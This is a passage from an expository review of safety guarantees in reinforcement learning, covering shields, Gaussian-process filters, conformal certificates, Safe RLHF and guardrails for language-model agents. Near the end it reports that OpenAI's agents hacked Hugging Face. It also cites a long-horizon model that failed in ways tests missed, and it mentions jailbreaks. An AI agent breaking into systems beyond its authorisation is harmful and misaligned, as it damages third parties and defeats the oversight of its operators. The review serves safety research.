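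| The graph | Nothing, but it shows which push can lead to the quarry | 0 |

The deadline is the only addition that assumes nothing about the dynamics. Each of the others assumes partial knowledge of them, and in the gate example three of these are almost the same assumption about $p$.

Perez and colleagues list a 2022 method by Cameron Voloshin and colleagues that has a PAC guarantee for LTL and assumes a generative model. The theorem implies that a generative model isn't enough on its own, so the method must also assume something about the transition probabilities or have a sample bound that depends on them.

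### How much a worst case matters

Alur and colleagues point out that algorithms for LTL work well in practice, even in continuous environments. They suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible, and that theorists need better measures of difficulty. The experiments of Bozkurt and colleagues fit this view. Their robot slipped to each side with probability 0.1, which is often enough for a learner to see slips quickly. At $p = 0.1$, the bound for the gate is 22 samples.

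For the part of a specification that describes the task, the worst case does little harm. If a delivery takes a million attempts on average, the operator would call it a failure long before it succeeded, so "deliver within an hour" is closer to what the operator wants than "eventually deliver". Adding a deadline therefore restores the guarantee without giving up anything the operator wants.

Rare events matter much more for the safety half. If a thousand robots each take 10,000 steps a day, a one-in-a-million chance of a fall at each step means about ten falls a day. A learner might see no falls in 100,000 training steps and still produce the policy that causes them. The environments in which the PAC guarantee fails therefore include ordinary machines with a rare, serious fault.

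No robot runs forever, so a designer might replace "never fall" with "don't fall during the robot's working life". This specification is finitary, but the training it requires grows with the deadline. Suppose $p$ is just large enough that the robot would leave the gate during its lifetime with a probability slightly above 0.1. Then no policy can be within 0.05 of the best in both worlds, and the bound for $\delta = 0.05$ is about 22 lifetimes of pushes, however long a lifetime is. If the policy must be within 0.001 of the best, the bound is more than a thousand lifetimes.

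A fleet could share that experience, or a simulator could supply it. But a simulator produces a one-in-a-million fault only if its programmers knew about the fault and included it. If they left it out, a billion fault-free steps in simulation provide no evidence of how often it happens on the real machine.

If programmers know about the fault, including it in the abstraction used to build a shield is a better use of that knowledge than sampling. The agent then has to learn only the delivery task, and a PAC guarantee is possible for that task if it has a deadline.

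## How far can a learned or partial model replace a known one?

A designer who can't write down the dynamics may still be able to measure them. Several methods let the agent fit a model to its own experience and then use that model much as a filter or planner uses a known one. A fitted model is wrong in places, so these methods also need a bound on its error. Most of them repeat the same four steps:

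1. Fit a model to the data collected so far.
2. Work out a band around each prediction that should contain the true next state.
3. Allow an action only if every outcome within the band is safe, and otherwise hand control to a backup policy.
4. Add the result to the data. The band narrows near the new data, so the agent can go further next time.

Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues published an early version for continuous systems in 2017. They used a Lyapunov function, which acts like the energy of a marble in a bowl. If every outcome within the band lowers the energy, the marble can't climb out. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out that the method relies on someone resetting the system at every time step, and that it computes the safe set on a grid of states, which limits it to small systems.

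### One step beside the ledge

Suppose the delivery robot drives parallel to the ledge, 20 centimetres from the edge. The floor slopes, so at each step the robot drifts sideways by an unknown distance that depends on where it is along the path. A stopped robot doesn't drift, so stopping is the backup policy.

A Gaussian process starts from the designer's guesses about how large the drift usually is and how quickly it changes from place to place. Suppose the typical size is 10 centimetres, the drift changes over distances of about a metre, and each measurement has an error of about 1 centimetre. The covariance between the drifts at two places $r$ metres apart is then $k(r) = 100\,e^{-r^2/2}$ square centimetres. After a single measurement $y$, the predicted drift $\mu$ at a place $r$ metres away and its standard deviation $\sigma$ are given by

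$$\mu = \frac{k(r)}{101}\,y, \qquad \sigma^2 = 100 - \frac{k(r)^2}{101}.$$

The robot has measured a drift of 4 centimetres towards the ledge. Half a metre further on, it is still 20 centimetres from the edge when the agent proposes another step. The formulas predict a drift of 3.5 centimetres with a standard deviation of 4.8, which would leave the robot 16.5 centimetres from the edge. A band of three standard deviations around that position runs from 2 to 31 centimetres from the edge. Even the worst case is on firm ground, so the robot takes the step. If the robot had taken the measurement a metre away instead of half a metre, the worst case would have been 6 centimetres beyond the edge, and it would have stopped.

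The robot drifts 4 centimetres again, which leaves it 16 centimetres from the edge. For the next step, another half-metre on, the predicted drift from both measurements is 3.1 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 3.4. In the worst case, the robot would end up 2.7 centimetres from the edge, so it can continue. With only the first measurement, it would have had to stop here.

Three standard deviations is a rule of thumb. To get a theorem, Vignola and colleagues multiply the standard deviation by

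$$\beta = B + \sqrt{2\big(\Gamma + 1 + \ln(m/\delta)\big)}.$$

Here $B$ limits how large and irregular the unknown function can be, $\Gamma$ is the most information the measurements could have provided, $m$ is the number of state variables, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. With $B = 3$, $\delta = 0.01$ and one measurement, $\beta$ is about 7. The worst case for the robot's first decision is then 17 centimetres beyond the edge, so the robot has to stop. If the measurement had been taken only 10 centimetres away, the worst case would be 6 centimetres short of the edge and the robot could continue. The wider band holds for every place and every episode at once, which a band of three standard deviations does not ensure.

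### What the bound takes for granted

The band is only as reliable as the assumption that the drift is smooth. A measurement far outside the band can refute this assumption, but measurements can't confirm it, because a strip of oil 5 centimetres wide can lie between two of them without affecting either. The designer therefore needs some knowledge of floors in general to draw any conclusions from the data about this one.

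Data are more useful for checking the noise. An operator can repeat a measurement a hundred times and estimate the usual spread fairly well. But the theorems also assume that the noise follows a particular distribution, usually Gaussian, or that it has a hard limit. A hundred repetitions provide almost no information about a jolt that happens once in ten thousand steps.

The robot also needs a safe place to take its first measurement. If the designer's guess about the drift is right to within three standard deviations, any place more than 30 centimetres from the edge is safe. No data can support that guess yet, because the robot hasn't moved. Vignola and colleagues, who define safety as a budget, assume a safe starting policy that serves the same purpose.

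An operator can test a backup policy by running it repeatedly, but needs enough trials to support a claim about its failure rate. The most important tests start near the boundary of the safe region, where a failed test is an accident. The operator could instead prove that the policy works, but this requires a model of at least the region where the policy operates.

### Recovery-based shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) assumes that the designer has a simple backup controller and a small safe set of states in which that controller can keep the system forever. Like other backup-based filters, its filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed number of backup steps, but it uses a Gaussian process to predict an ellipsoid of likely states at each step. The filter accepts the action if every ellipsoid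 avoids the failure states and the last one lies inside the small safe set. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

This gives a high-probability guarantee that holds during learning, but only once the model is well calibrated. The risk of a whole run is at most the sum of the risks allowed at each step. If each step is allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 0.9, but a run of 10,000 steps has no guarantee. A designer can cover an endless run by allowing less and less risk over time, so the total stays finite.

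Because this method treats the predictions as Gaussian, lowering the allowed risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 widens the band only from 3.7 to 4.3 standard deviations. A method that estimated the risk by simulating random outcomes would need about 46,000 simulations without a violation, at every step, to confirm with 99 per cent confidence that the risk is no higher than 1 in 10,000.

The saving depends on the distribution being Gaussian. If only the variance were known, up to 7 per cent of outcomes could lie more than 3.7 standard deviations from the mean. The paper also sizes its ellipsoids using the one-dimensional normal curve, but in four dimensions about 1 outcome in 130 falls outside an ellipsoid of that size. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is still correct for the chance of crossing any one straight wall, so the error matters less for simple constraints.

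Goodall tested the method on ten simulated tasks, with five runs of each. The table gives the probability of safety and the average return at the end of training for five of the tasks. The comparison includes constrained policy optimisation and a predictive shield that had the exact dynamics and ran without noise or disturbances.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Shield with exact dynamics | Constrained policy optimisation |
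|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole at a target speed | 100%, 31 | 100%, 65 | 98%, 152 |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 100%, 91 | 100%, 81 | 99.5%, −30 |
| Pass an awkwardly placed obstacle | 100%, 23 | 100%, 20 | 94%, 15 |
| Cross a region with several constraints | 100%, 16 | 100%, 11 | 92%, 9 |
| Hop forward without falling | 100%, 1,000 | 100%, 1,000 | 98%, 1,005 |

The perfect scores don't cover all of training. Goodall acknowledges that poorly calibrated models led to violations early on. The model learns its smoothness and noise settings from the data, so its error bands are least reliable when there is little data.

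The hopping robot's result is also weak evidence about learning. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted, and the robot earned its 1,000 points by staying upright. The backup controller that kept it safe came from a linear approximation of the simulator's equations, so it relied on dynamics that the method otherwise treats as unknown.

### A cautious policy as the starting point

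SOOPER, a method by Wendl and colleagues, applies the same idea to a budget on expected cost. The designer supplies a conservative policy, which can come from an imperfect simulator or from recorded data. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the agent's proposed action and then following the conservative policy. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the conservative policy takes control. For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the agent can take an action with an estimated future cost of 3, but not one with an estimate of 5.

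The agent trains inside its learned model. A simulated run ends whenever the conservative policy would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would have collected from there. This encourages the agent to find safe behaviour that collects more reward. A bonus for visiting uncertain states leads it to gather data that make later estimates less pessimistic.

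Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode, including the first. They also prove that regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with always using the best policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The safety guarantee covers only expected cost, and they leave guarantees about avoiding particular states to future work.

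The proof relies on the strong assumption that, from every state, the conservative policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best policy. A designer may know that the conservative policy is cautious on the routes it normally takes, but the new policy can hand over control in a state the conservative policy has never visited.

The proof also needs a very large allowance for model error. Suppose the cost per step and the kernel are both at most 1, the discount factor is 0.99, there are four state variables, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the error band is three standard deviations wide. The formula then multiplies the model's uncertainty by about 8,900, so an uncertainty of 0.001 in one prediction adds almost 9 to the estimated cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1.

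Vignola and colleagues try to avoid such pessimism by drawing plausible models at random and requiring the policy to stay within budget, with a margin, under each of them. Their guarantee holds only if at least one of the models is close to the truth. Suppose there are four state variables, $B$ is 2, and a random function from the prior stays within the required tolerance of zero about 5 per cent of the time. By their formula, you would need about 1.4 billion models to be 95 per cent sure that at least one is close enough. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

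SOOPER's experiments also go beyond its theory, because they use an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process. Wendl and colleagues trained conservative policies under altered dynamics and then continued learning under the true dynamics, on five simulated tasks with five random seeds each. Of the four methods, only SOOPER stayed within budget throughout learning on every task. They also ran it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the conservative policy's reward and stayed within budget throughout.

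### A certificate after training

Conformal prediction bounds a model's error without assuming that the system is smooth or the noise Gaussian. The designer runs the system, records how far each prediction was from the actual outcome, and sorts the errors. With 1,000 recorded errors, the next error will be no larger than the 901st smallest with probability at least 0.9. The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the recorded errors and the new one were equally likely to occur in any order.

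Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use this to certify a trained policy. Their method, ReCORS, predicts the states a policy will reach over a fixed number of steps and surrounds each one with a conformal band. A starting state passes if none of its bands touches a failure state. If a share $v$ of $n$ random starting states passes, the probability that a run is safe is at least

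$$\Big(v - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2n}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\Big)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that a run leaves its bands and $\delta$ is the chance that the sample of starting states is misleading. The experiments use 2,000 starting states, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Even if every starting state passes, the formula gives only 0.83.

The theorem assumes that the bands hold with probability 0.9 from each starting state separately, whereas ordinary conformal prediction ensures this only on average over starting states. Under the weaker assumption, the formula would subtract 0.1 instead of multiplying by 0.9, which makes little difference when nearly all starting states pass.

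Long runs are a more serious limit. One version of the method divides the 10 per cent error allowance equally among the steps. In a 50-step run, each step gets 0.2 per cent, and its band must be as wide as the second-largest of 1,000 recorded errors. Beyond 100 steps, 1,000 recordings are too few to give any finite band. Another version scores each run as a whole, so it doesn't need to divide the allowance, but in most of the experiments the two versions gave almost the same results.

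Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five other methods on seven simulated tasks. They trained the policy and model together to steer the policy towards behaviour the model could predict well. In the pole-balancing task, none of the other methods had a useful certificate beyond 20 steps, while ReCORS had one for at least 50. Two of the other methods also did well in some drone tasks, but only because their drones had learned to hover in place, which earned almost no reward.

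The guarantee holds with high probability for a fixed number of steps taken by the finished policy. It does not cover learning, which starts with random actions. Ma and colleagues do report few violations over runs much longer than they could certify.

### Barrier functions on a learned model

Barrier filters are fast when the system's dynamics are control-affine, meaning linear in the command. A general learned model loses this property, so the filter has to solve a harder optimisation problem at every step. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeCARL, a method that learns a control-affine model. It starts with a rough physical model and learns the remaining error. For a simulated pole on a cart, the filter solved its problem in 0.38 milliseconds, compared with 2.51 milliseconds for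 a version without the control-affine structure.

SafeCARL adds a margin $M$ to the usual barrier condition:

$$h(\hat{x}_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k) + M,$$

where $\hat{x}_{k+1}$ is the predicted next state and $\gamma$ here sets how quickly $h$ may fall. The margin comes from recent errors in predicting the barrier condition.

Data are not exchangeable while a robot is learning, because its model and behaviour keep changing. SafeCARL therefore uses adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the margin whenever an error exceeds it and narrows it slightly otherwise.

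Zhou and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each system, starting with incorrect values for quantities such as the drone's mass. They counted a simulation as safe only if none of its training episodes contained a violation.

| System | With the margin | Barrier without the margin | No barrier, less structured model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 100% | 19% | 0% |
| Drone | 98% | 0% | 0% |

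Most of the violations without the margin were slight. With the cart, the lowest value of $h$ averaged −0.013, where $h$ is 1 at the centre of the safe set and 0 at its edge. But if a filter aims for the exact edge, even a small model error will take the system over it.

Zhou and colleagues present the guarantee as valid during learning with high probability, with a failure probability of 0.02. The adaptive rule supports a weaker claim, because it corrects the margin so that about 2 per cent of errors exceed it over many steps but doesn't ensure a 2 per cent risk at any particular step. Even a 2 per cent risk at each step would not mean 98 safe runs out of 100, since each run has many steps. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, though 100 safe runs show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 3 per cent of runs fail.

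*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) extends learned barriers to three simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit. It trains an ensemble of control-affine neural networks on a million recorded transitions before the agent starts learning. Over the next million steps, it had fewer violations than three Lagrangian-style methods on every robot, but it still had some.

CAPSULE has no theorem on how often violations will occur, and its filter can relax the barrier condition, at a penalty, when no command satisfies it. CAPSULE's margin may also be too narrow in unfamiliar states, because the formula averages the noise that each network in the ensemble predicts but leaves out how much the networks disagree, which is the usual sign that data are missing. Narava and colleagues nonetheless describe the ensemble as capturing the model's total uncertainty.

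### Temporal specifications with a learned model, or none

The methods so far keep the system within a set of states or a budget. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead enforces temporal safety specifications, such as a rule that a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. It combines the system with an automaton, as specification-guided learning does, and trains one policy to do the task and a backup policy to minimize the probability of a violation. The shield allows the task policy's action if the risk of taking it and then switching to the backup is below a threshold.

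When the shield rejects an action, RECREG also gives that action a value of zero, the lowest possible if rewards are never negative, so the task policy learns to stop proposing it. An ordinary filter blocks the action without training the agent to avoid it.

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the shield estimates the risk.

| Mode | Source of the risk estimate | Guarantee | Does it hold during learning? |
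|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | A run is safe with at least a chosen probability | Yes, from the first step |
| Model-based | Probabilities estimated from counts | The same, with high confidence | Only after enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | Running estimates, as in Q-learning | The same, in the limit | No |

None of these is categorical, because the allowed risk must be above zero. Even the exact mode can only promise a chosen probability.

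The condition for the model-based mode defeats much of its purpose. For a system with 100 states, a horizon of 10 steps and an error tolerance of 0.01, the theorem requires about a hundred million visits to each state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithms. This includes the dangerous pairs, so the delivery robot would have to try driving off the ledge about a hundred million times before the theorem guaranteed that the shield would stop it.

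All three modes also assume that, for some number of steps $H$, if the risk of an eventual violation is above the threshold, the risk within $H$ steps is above it too. Goodall and Belardinelli justify this with examples such as a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop and soon hits it. The assumption is harder to meet when hazards are slow. Suppose the robot at the gate has a backup policy that always pushes towards the quarry, and each push moves it there with probability one in a million. With a threshold of 0.01, $H$ has to be about 10,000. The designer can't know this without knowing the probability, and the same difficulty arises with recurrence times.

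Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG on small simulated worlds with ten random seeds. They report that it met the required probability of safety in almost all of them and that most of the shortfalls were in larger worlds. On four tasks, they compared RECREG's exact mode with another shield that also knows the probabilities. RECREG got more reward on all four. On a media-streaming task, it was safe in 95.1 per cent of runs, which is below the target of 96 per cent but within the margin of error.

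They also built a version for the Atari game Seaquest, in which a neural network learns to predict future game states from images. This version had a low violation rate and higher returns than the methods they compared it with. The theory covers it only if the network's predictions are accurate enough, which nobody has proved.

### How much experience a model saves

Learned models can also reduce the number of trials an agent needs. In 2021, Moritz Zanger and colleagues reported that their constrained algorithm matched model-free performance with 10 to 20 times fewer training samples. This works because an agent with a model can practise on simulated runs, so each real step contributes to many updates.

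Later results partly support this figure, though they come from small systems. Goodall found that the policy learned with a Gaussian process reached the best possible score on the basic pole-balancing task more than ten times faster than two model-free methods, constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method. But Goodall's method started with a working backup controller, which the model-free methods lacked. SafeCARL converged on its version of the task in about ten episodes, starting with a rough physical model. Zhou and colleagues compared it only with other model-based methods, so this result doesn't show whether it needs fewer episodes than model-free learning.

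The number of samples saved also depends on whether one counts recorded data. CAPSULE and its competitors each trained for a million steps, but CAPSULE had already used another million recorded transitions to learn its model. One experiment with SOOPER started from a conservative policy trained on two million recorded transitions. Recorded data may be cheap and safe to collect, for example from people driving the machine, so a method can need fewer risky trials even when it doesn't need fewer samples in total.

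### When conditions change

A learned model describes the conditions under which the agent collected its data. Suppose a robot has measured its drift 100 times at one place on a dry floor, and the average is about 4 centimetres. The standard deviation of this estimate is now 0.1 centimetres, which gives a high-confidence upper bound of 4.3 centimetres. If the floor then gets wet and the drift rises to 12 centimetres, the filter will still approve a step when the robot is 10 centimetres from the edge, and the robot will fall.

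The band gives no warning because its width depends on where the robot has taken measurements, not on the values it measured. The measurement $y$ doesn't appear in the formula for $\sigma^2$ above. Suppose the robot is 20 centimetres from the edge and survives its first wet step. The new measurement raises the predicted drift only from 4 to 4.08 centimetres, because it is one of 101, and the band becomes slightly narrower.

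A separate monitor would detect the change immediately, because the drift was 8 centimetres more than predicted and measurements are normally accurate to about 1 centimetre. The robot could then discard its old data and return to its original wide band. But this works only if the robot has enough room to stay safe during the first unexpected drift and its backup policy still works. Stopping might not work on a wet slope, because the robot could slide.

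Conformal bands have the same weakness, since recordings from a dry floor are not exchangeable with runs on a wet one. Adaptive conformal prediction widens the band after an error, which helps only if survivable errors come before one that causes a fall.

A change of policy, like a change of weather, can put the robot in conditions for which it has little or no data, as when it learns to drive faster. With suitable settings, a Gaussian process's uncertainty band will widen at the new speeds because they are far from the old measurements. The band won't widen in response to a change in something that isn't an input, such as the wetness of the floor or the weight of a parcel. A designer who suspects that wetness matters can add a sensor for it, or assume a drift of up to 12 centimetres everywhere, which means the robot must keep further from the edge even on dry days.

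## Do these guarantees carry over to language models and AI agents?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. This process is an MDP if the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, point out that the transitions are then deterministic, because the next state is the old text plus the new token. A program can therefore simulate these dynamics exactly without having to learn them.

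Knowing the dynamics is of limited help with language models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ texts of 100 tokens, far too many for a linear program or for the game used to construct a shield. The designer also has to specify which states are failures, which was obvious for a robot beside a ledge but is hard for text because no formula identifies the harmful texts.

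When a language model acts as an agent that buys things, runs commands or advises people, the dynamics are no longer known. The state then includes the computer, the network and the user, and the next state depends on how they react. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that sees only text about the world and generally doesn't know the world's true state or transitions. Developers can also fail to anticipate how an agent will behave. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured.

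### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A single score has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, a refusal is usually harmless but unhelpful.

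Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separate the two and turn the problem into a constrained MDP:

1. Crowdworkers label a response "safe" only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings.
3. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. Its score is positive for responses it considers harmful and negative for those it considers safe.
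4. The language model learns to maximise the reward minus a Lagrange multiplier times the cost, and the multiplier adjusts to the recent average cost.

Because of the labels, a response's cost roughly indicates how likely the response is to be labelled "harmful". For a cost of $C$, the probability should be about $1/(1+e^{-C})$, which is 88 per cent for a cost of 2 and 12 per cent for a cost of −2.

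Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for new prompts that still drew harmful responses. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human judges also found the final model more helpful, raising its Elo score, a rating based on pairwise comparisons, by 364 points. This is equivalent on the usual scale to winning about 89 per cent of comparisons with the original model.

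They also tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones improved the model less than the adjustable multiplier did. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were small and the conversations lasted only one turn.

### What the constraint limits

Dai and colleagues start with the requirement that every response has a cost of at most zero. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they replace it with a limit on the average:

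$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0,$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter.

This is weaker than an ordinary cost budget. When costs can't be negative, a limit on the average also limits how often large costs occur. Here costs can be negative, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If nine responses in ten have a cost of 1 and the tenth has a cost of −10, the average is −0.1. The language model then satisfies the constraint with $d = 0$, even though the cost model classes 90 per cent of its responses as harmful. Nothing like this happened in the experiments, but the constraint doesn't guarantee the measured figure of 2.45 per cent.

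The average is also over the prompts used in training. If one prompt in a thousand asks how to make a weapon, the model could answer every such prompt and barely raise its average cost. But a user who wants to build a weapon will mostly ask such questions.

The cost is only a prediction of what people would say. A cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.8 per cent of test responses correctly as safe or harmful, and picked the more harmful of two responses 70.4 per cent of the time. Training a language model against this score can make the errors matter more, because it favours helpful responses whose harm the cost model has missed. Planning with a slightly wrong dynamics model exceeds the budget for the same reason. The human labels are the best evidence that this was not a large problem here, because they don't depend on the cost model.

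Later methods mostly change the constraint or how they enforce it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty, while *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the alternating updates to models that also process images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes. It also describes three other methods. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, which should make it harder to offset a few very harmful responses with many safe ones. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

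A high-confidence guarantee accounts for the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of responses. If the cost model wrongly scores a dangerous answer as safe, more samples will only make the developer more confident in the wrong score.

### A safety budget for each response

Ji and colleagues aim for the stricter requirement that each response stays within its budget with probability 1. Their method, InferenceGuard, adds the remaining budget $z$ to the state. If token $t$ has a safety cost of $c_t$, the budget changes by the rule

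$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

Once $z$ reaches zero, the penalty is infinite. SOOPER also keeps a running total of cost, but it switches to a conservative policy before the budget runs out.

By the theorem, if the best policy for this modified problem has a finite expected penalty, it stays within the budget almost surely, because any positive probability of using up the budget would make the expected penalty infinite. The theorem applies only if costs are never negative, so the scores of a cost model like that of Dai and colleagues need adjusting first. Some policy with a finite expected penalty must also exist. This is plausible for a chatbot that can always decline to answer, as long as the cost function scores refusals as safe.

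Finding the best policy is a separate problem. InferenceGuard samples several continuations, discards those that have used up the budget or that a small neural network predicts will probably do so, and keeps the most helpful of the rest. This resembles a filter that simulates each action before allowing it, but here the simulator is exact because adding tokens to a text has no hidden effects. However, the method can choose only among the continuations it samples.

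In experiments, InferenceGuard kept 91.04 per cent of responses within budget when it guided Alpaca-7B, and 100 per cent when it guided Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been through Safe RLHF. With Alpaca-7B, the practical search therefore fell about 9 percentage points short of "almost surely". Methods that used a Lagrange multiplier had reasonable average costs, but some of their individual responses still exceeded the budget.

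This test used the cost model of Dai and colleagues to determine which responses counted as safe, and InferenceGuard used the same kind of score to choose its responses. Even the perfect result therefore shows only that the search can satisfy that cost model. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) to future work.

### Filtering an agent's actions by their consequences

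A chatbot can usually avoid harm by refusing to answer, but if an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, doing nothing can cause a crash. Pandya and colleagues therefore build ReGuard, a guardrail that works as a safety filter with a learned recovery policy.

They define failure by what happens in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget, whatever the agent's text looks like. In their driving task, the simulator provides the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the road. ReGuard, a small language model, learns from this signal to predict the smallest distance that will occur later. It receives only a written description of the scene, so it has to infer the car's situation from text.

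The table shows what happened when each guardrail or model drove the car itself. The model that learned from an AI judge was trained on another language model's labels of each action as safe or unsafe. GPT-5 and GPT-4o, two general-purpose models from OpenAI, had no training for the task.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail that sees the simulator's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
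| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model that learned from an AI judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Learning from real outcomes helped, but a failure rate of 18.8 per cent is far short of categorical safety. Some of the failures may have been unavoidable from where the car started. Others happened because ReGuard's monitor wrongly treated actions as safe. When an action led to a situation from which the recovery policy could not save the car, the monitor gave a warning only 56 per cent of the time.

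The theory allows for hidden facts about the world, but its value function averages over what the agent may observe next, whereas Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is based on the worst disturbance. The difference doesn't matter if each action has only one possible result. But if a shop's website charged a customer twice on one purchase in a million, averaging could make the purchase look safe. Pandya and colleagues mention a worst-case version but do not use it in their main formulation.

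In a further experiment, ReGuard advised a driver simulated by another language model, and stepped in when the driver was about to do something unsafe. It helped less when the driver was less willing to follow advice. Failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent with an ordinary driver, but just from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent with one who followed advice only if it seemed urgent. A real person might ignore the advice for reasons the simulation doesn't include.

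Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator with reliable safety signals, which many agent tasks still lack, and that each guardrail works for one fixed specification. In a shopping task, they could check exactly whether a basket cost less than 50 dollars, but they tested only eight starting baskets. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much more general approach, in which AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The shield for the water tank is a small example. Its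 world model consists of the bounds on how fast water flows in and out, its specification is that the tank must not overflow, and its verifier is the program that solves the game.

According to the proposal, the world model should include every future effect that is relevant to the specification and, if feasible, should include too many possible effects rather than too few. This works for a tank, but an agent with a web browser can affect millions of people and programs. If the model assumes that any email could make its reader do something terrible, the agent can't send any emails at all. A more precise model has to rule out some reactions, and no amount of experience can show that a rare reaction is impossible.

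*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews research on learned world models and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. For example, a model could correctly predict the effects of almost every computer command but fail to predict that one of them deletes the backups. Errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

Another obstacle is specifying harm, which depends on context. A list of lethal doses helps a nurse avoid them but could also help a poisoner. Crowdworkers in the Safe RLHF study had an agreement rate of only 66.5 per cent on safety, even with written guidelines and 14 categories of harm. A formal specification has to settle such disputed cases before the agent encounters them.

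One reply is that a guarantee for a narrow domain doesn't need a model of the whole world. Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model need not be complete, because how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people use the system. Suppose a shopping agent can spend money only through one payment server, which rejects any purchase that would take the total above 50 dollars. The designer can guarantee the spending limit without predicting what the agent will try to buy or what any shop will offer.

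This guarantee holds, but only for what the specification mentions. The agent could still spend 40 dollars on something dangerous, or send the user's address to a stranger. Narrow guarantees therefore suit systems with a few well-understood ways to cause harm. They are less convincing for a general assistant, which is useful largely because it can act in many ways.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their own world models while building a simplified, symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites early work on measuring the error this simplification introduces. Like other learned models, these world models would need some assumption about situations missing from the data.

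### Safety cases for training runs

AI companies have not waited for guarantees of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this incident and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities as reasons to strengthen OpenAI's safeguards. The company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.

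In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

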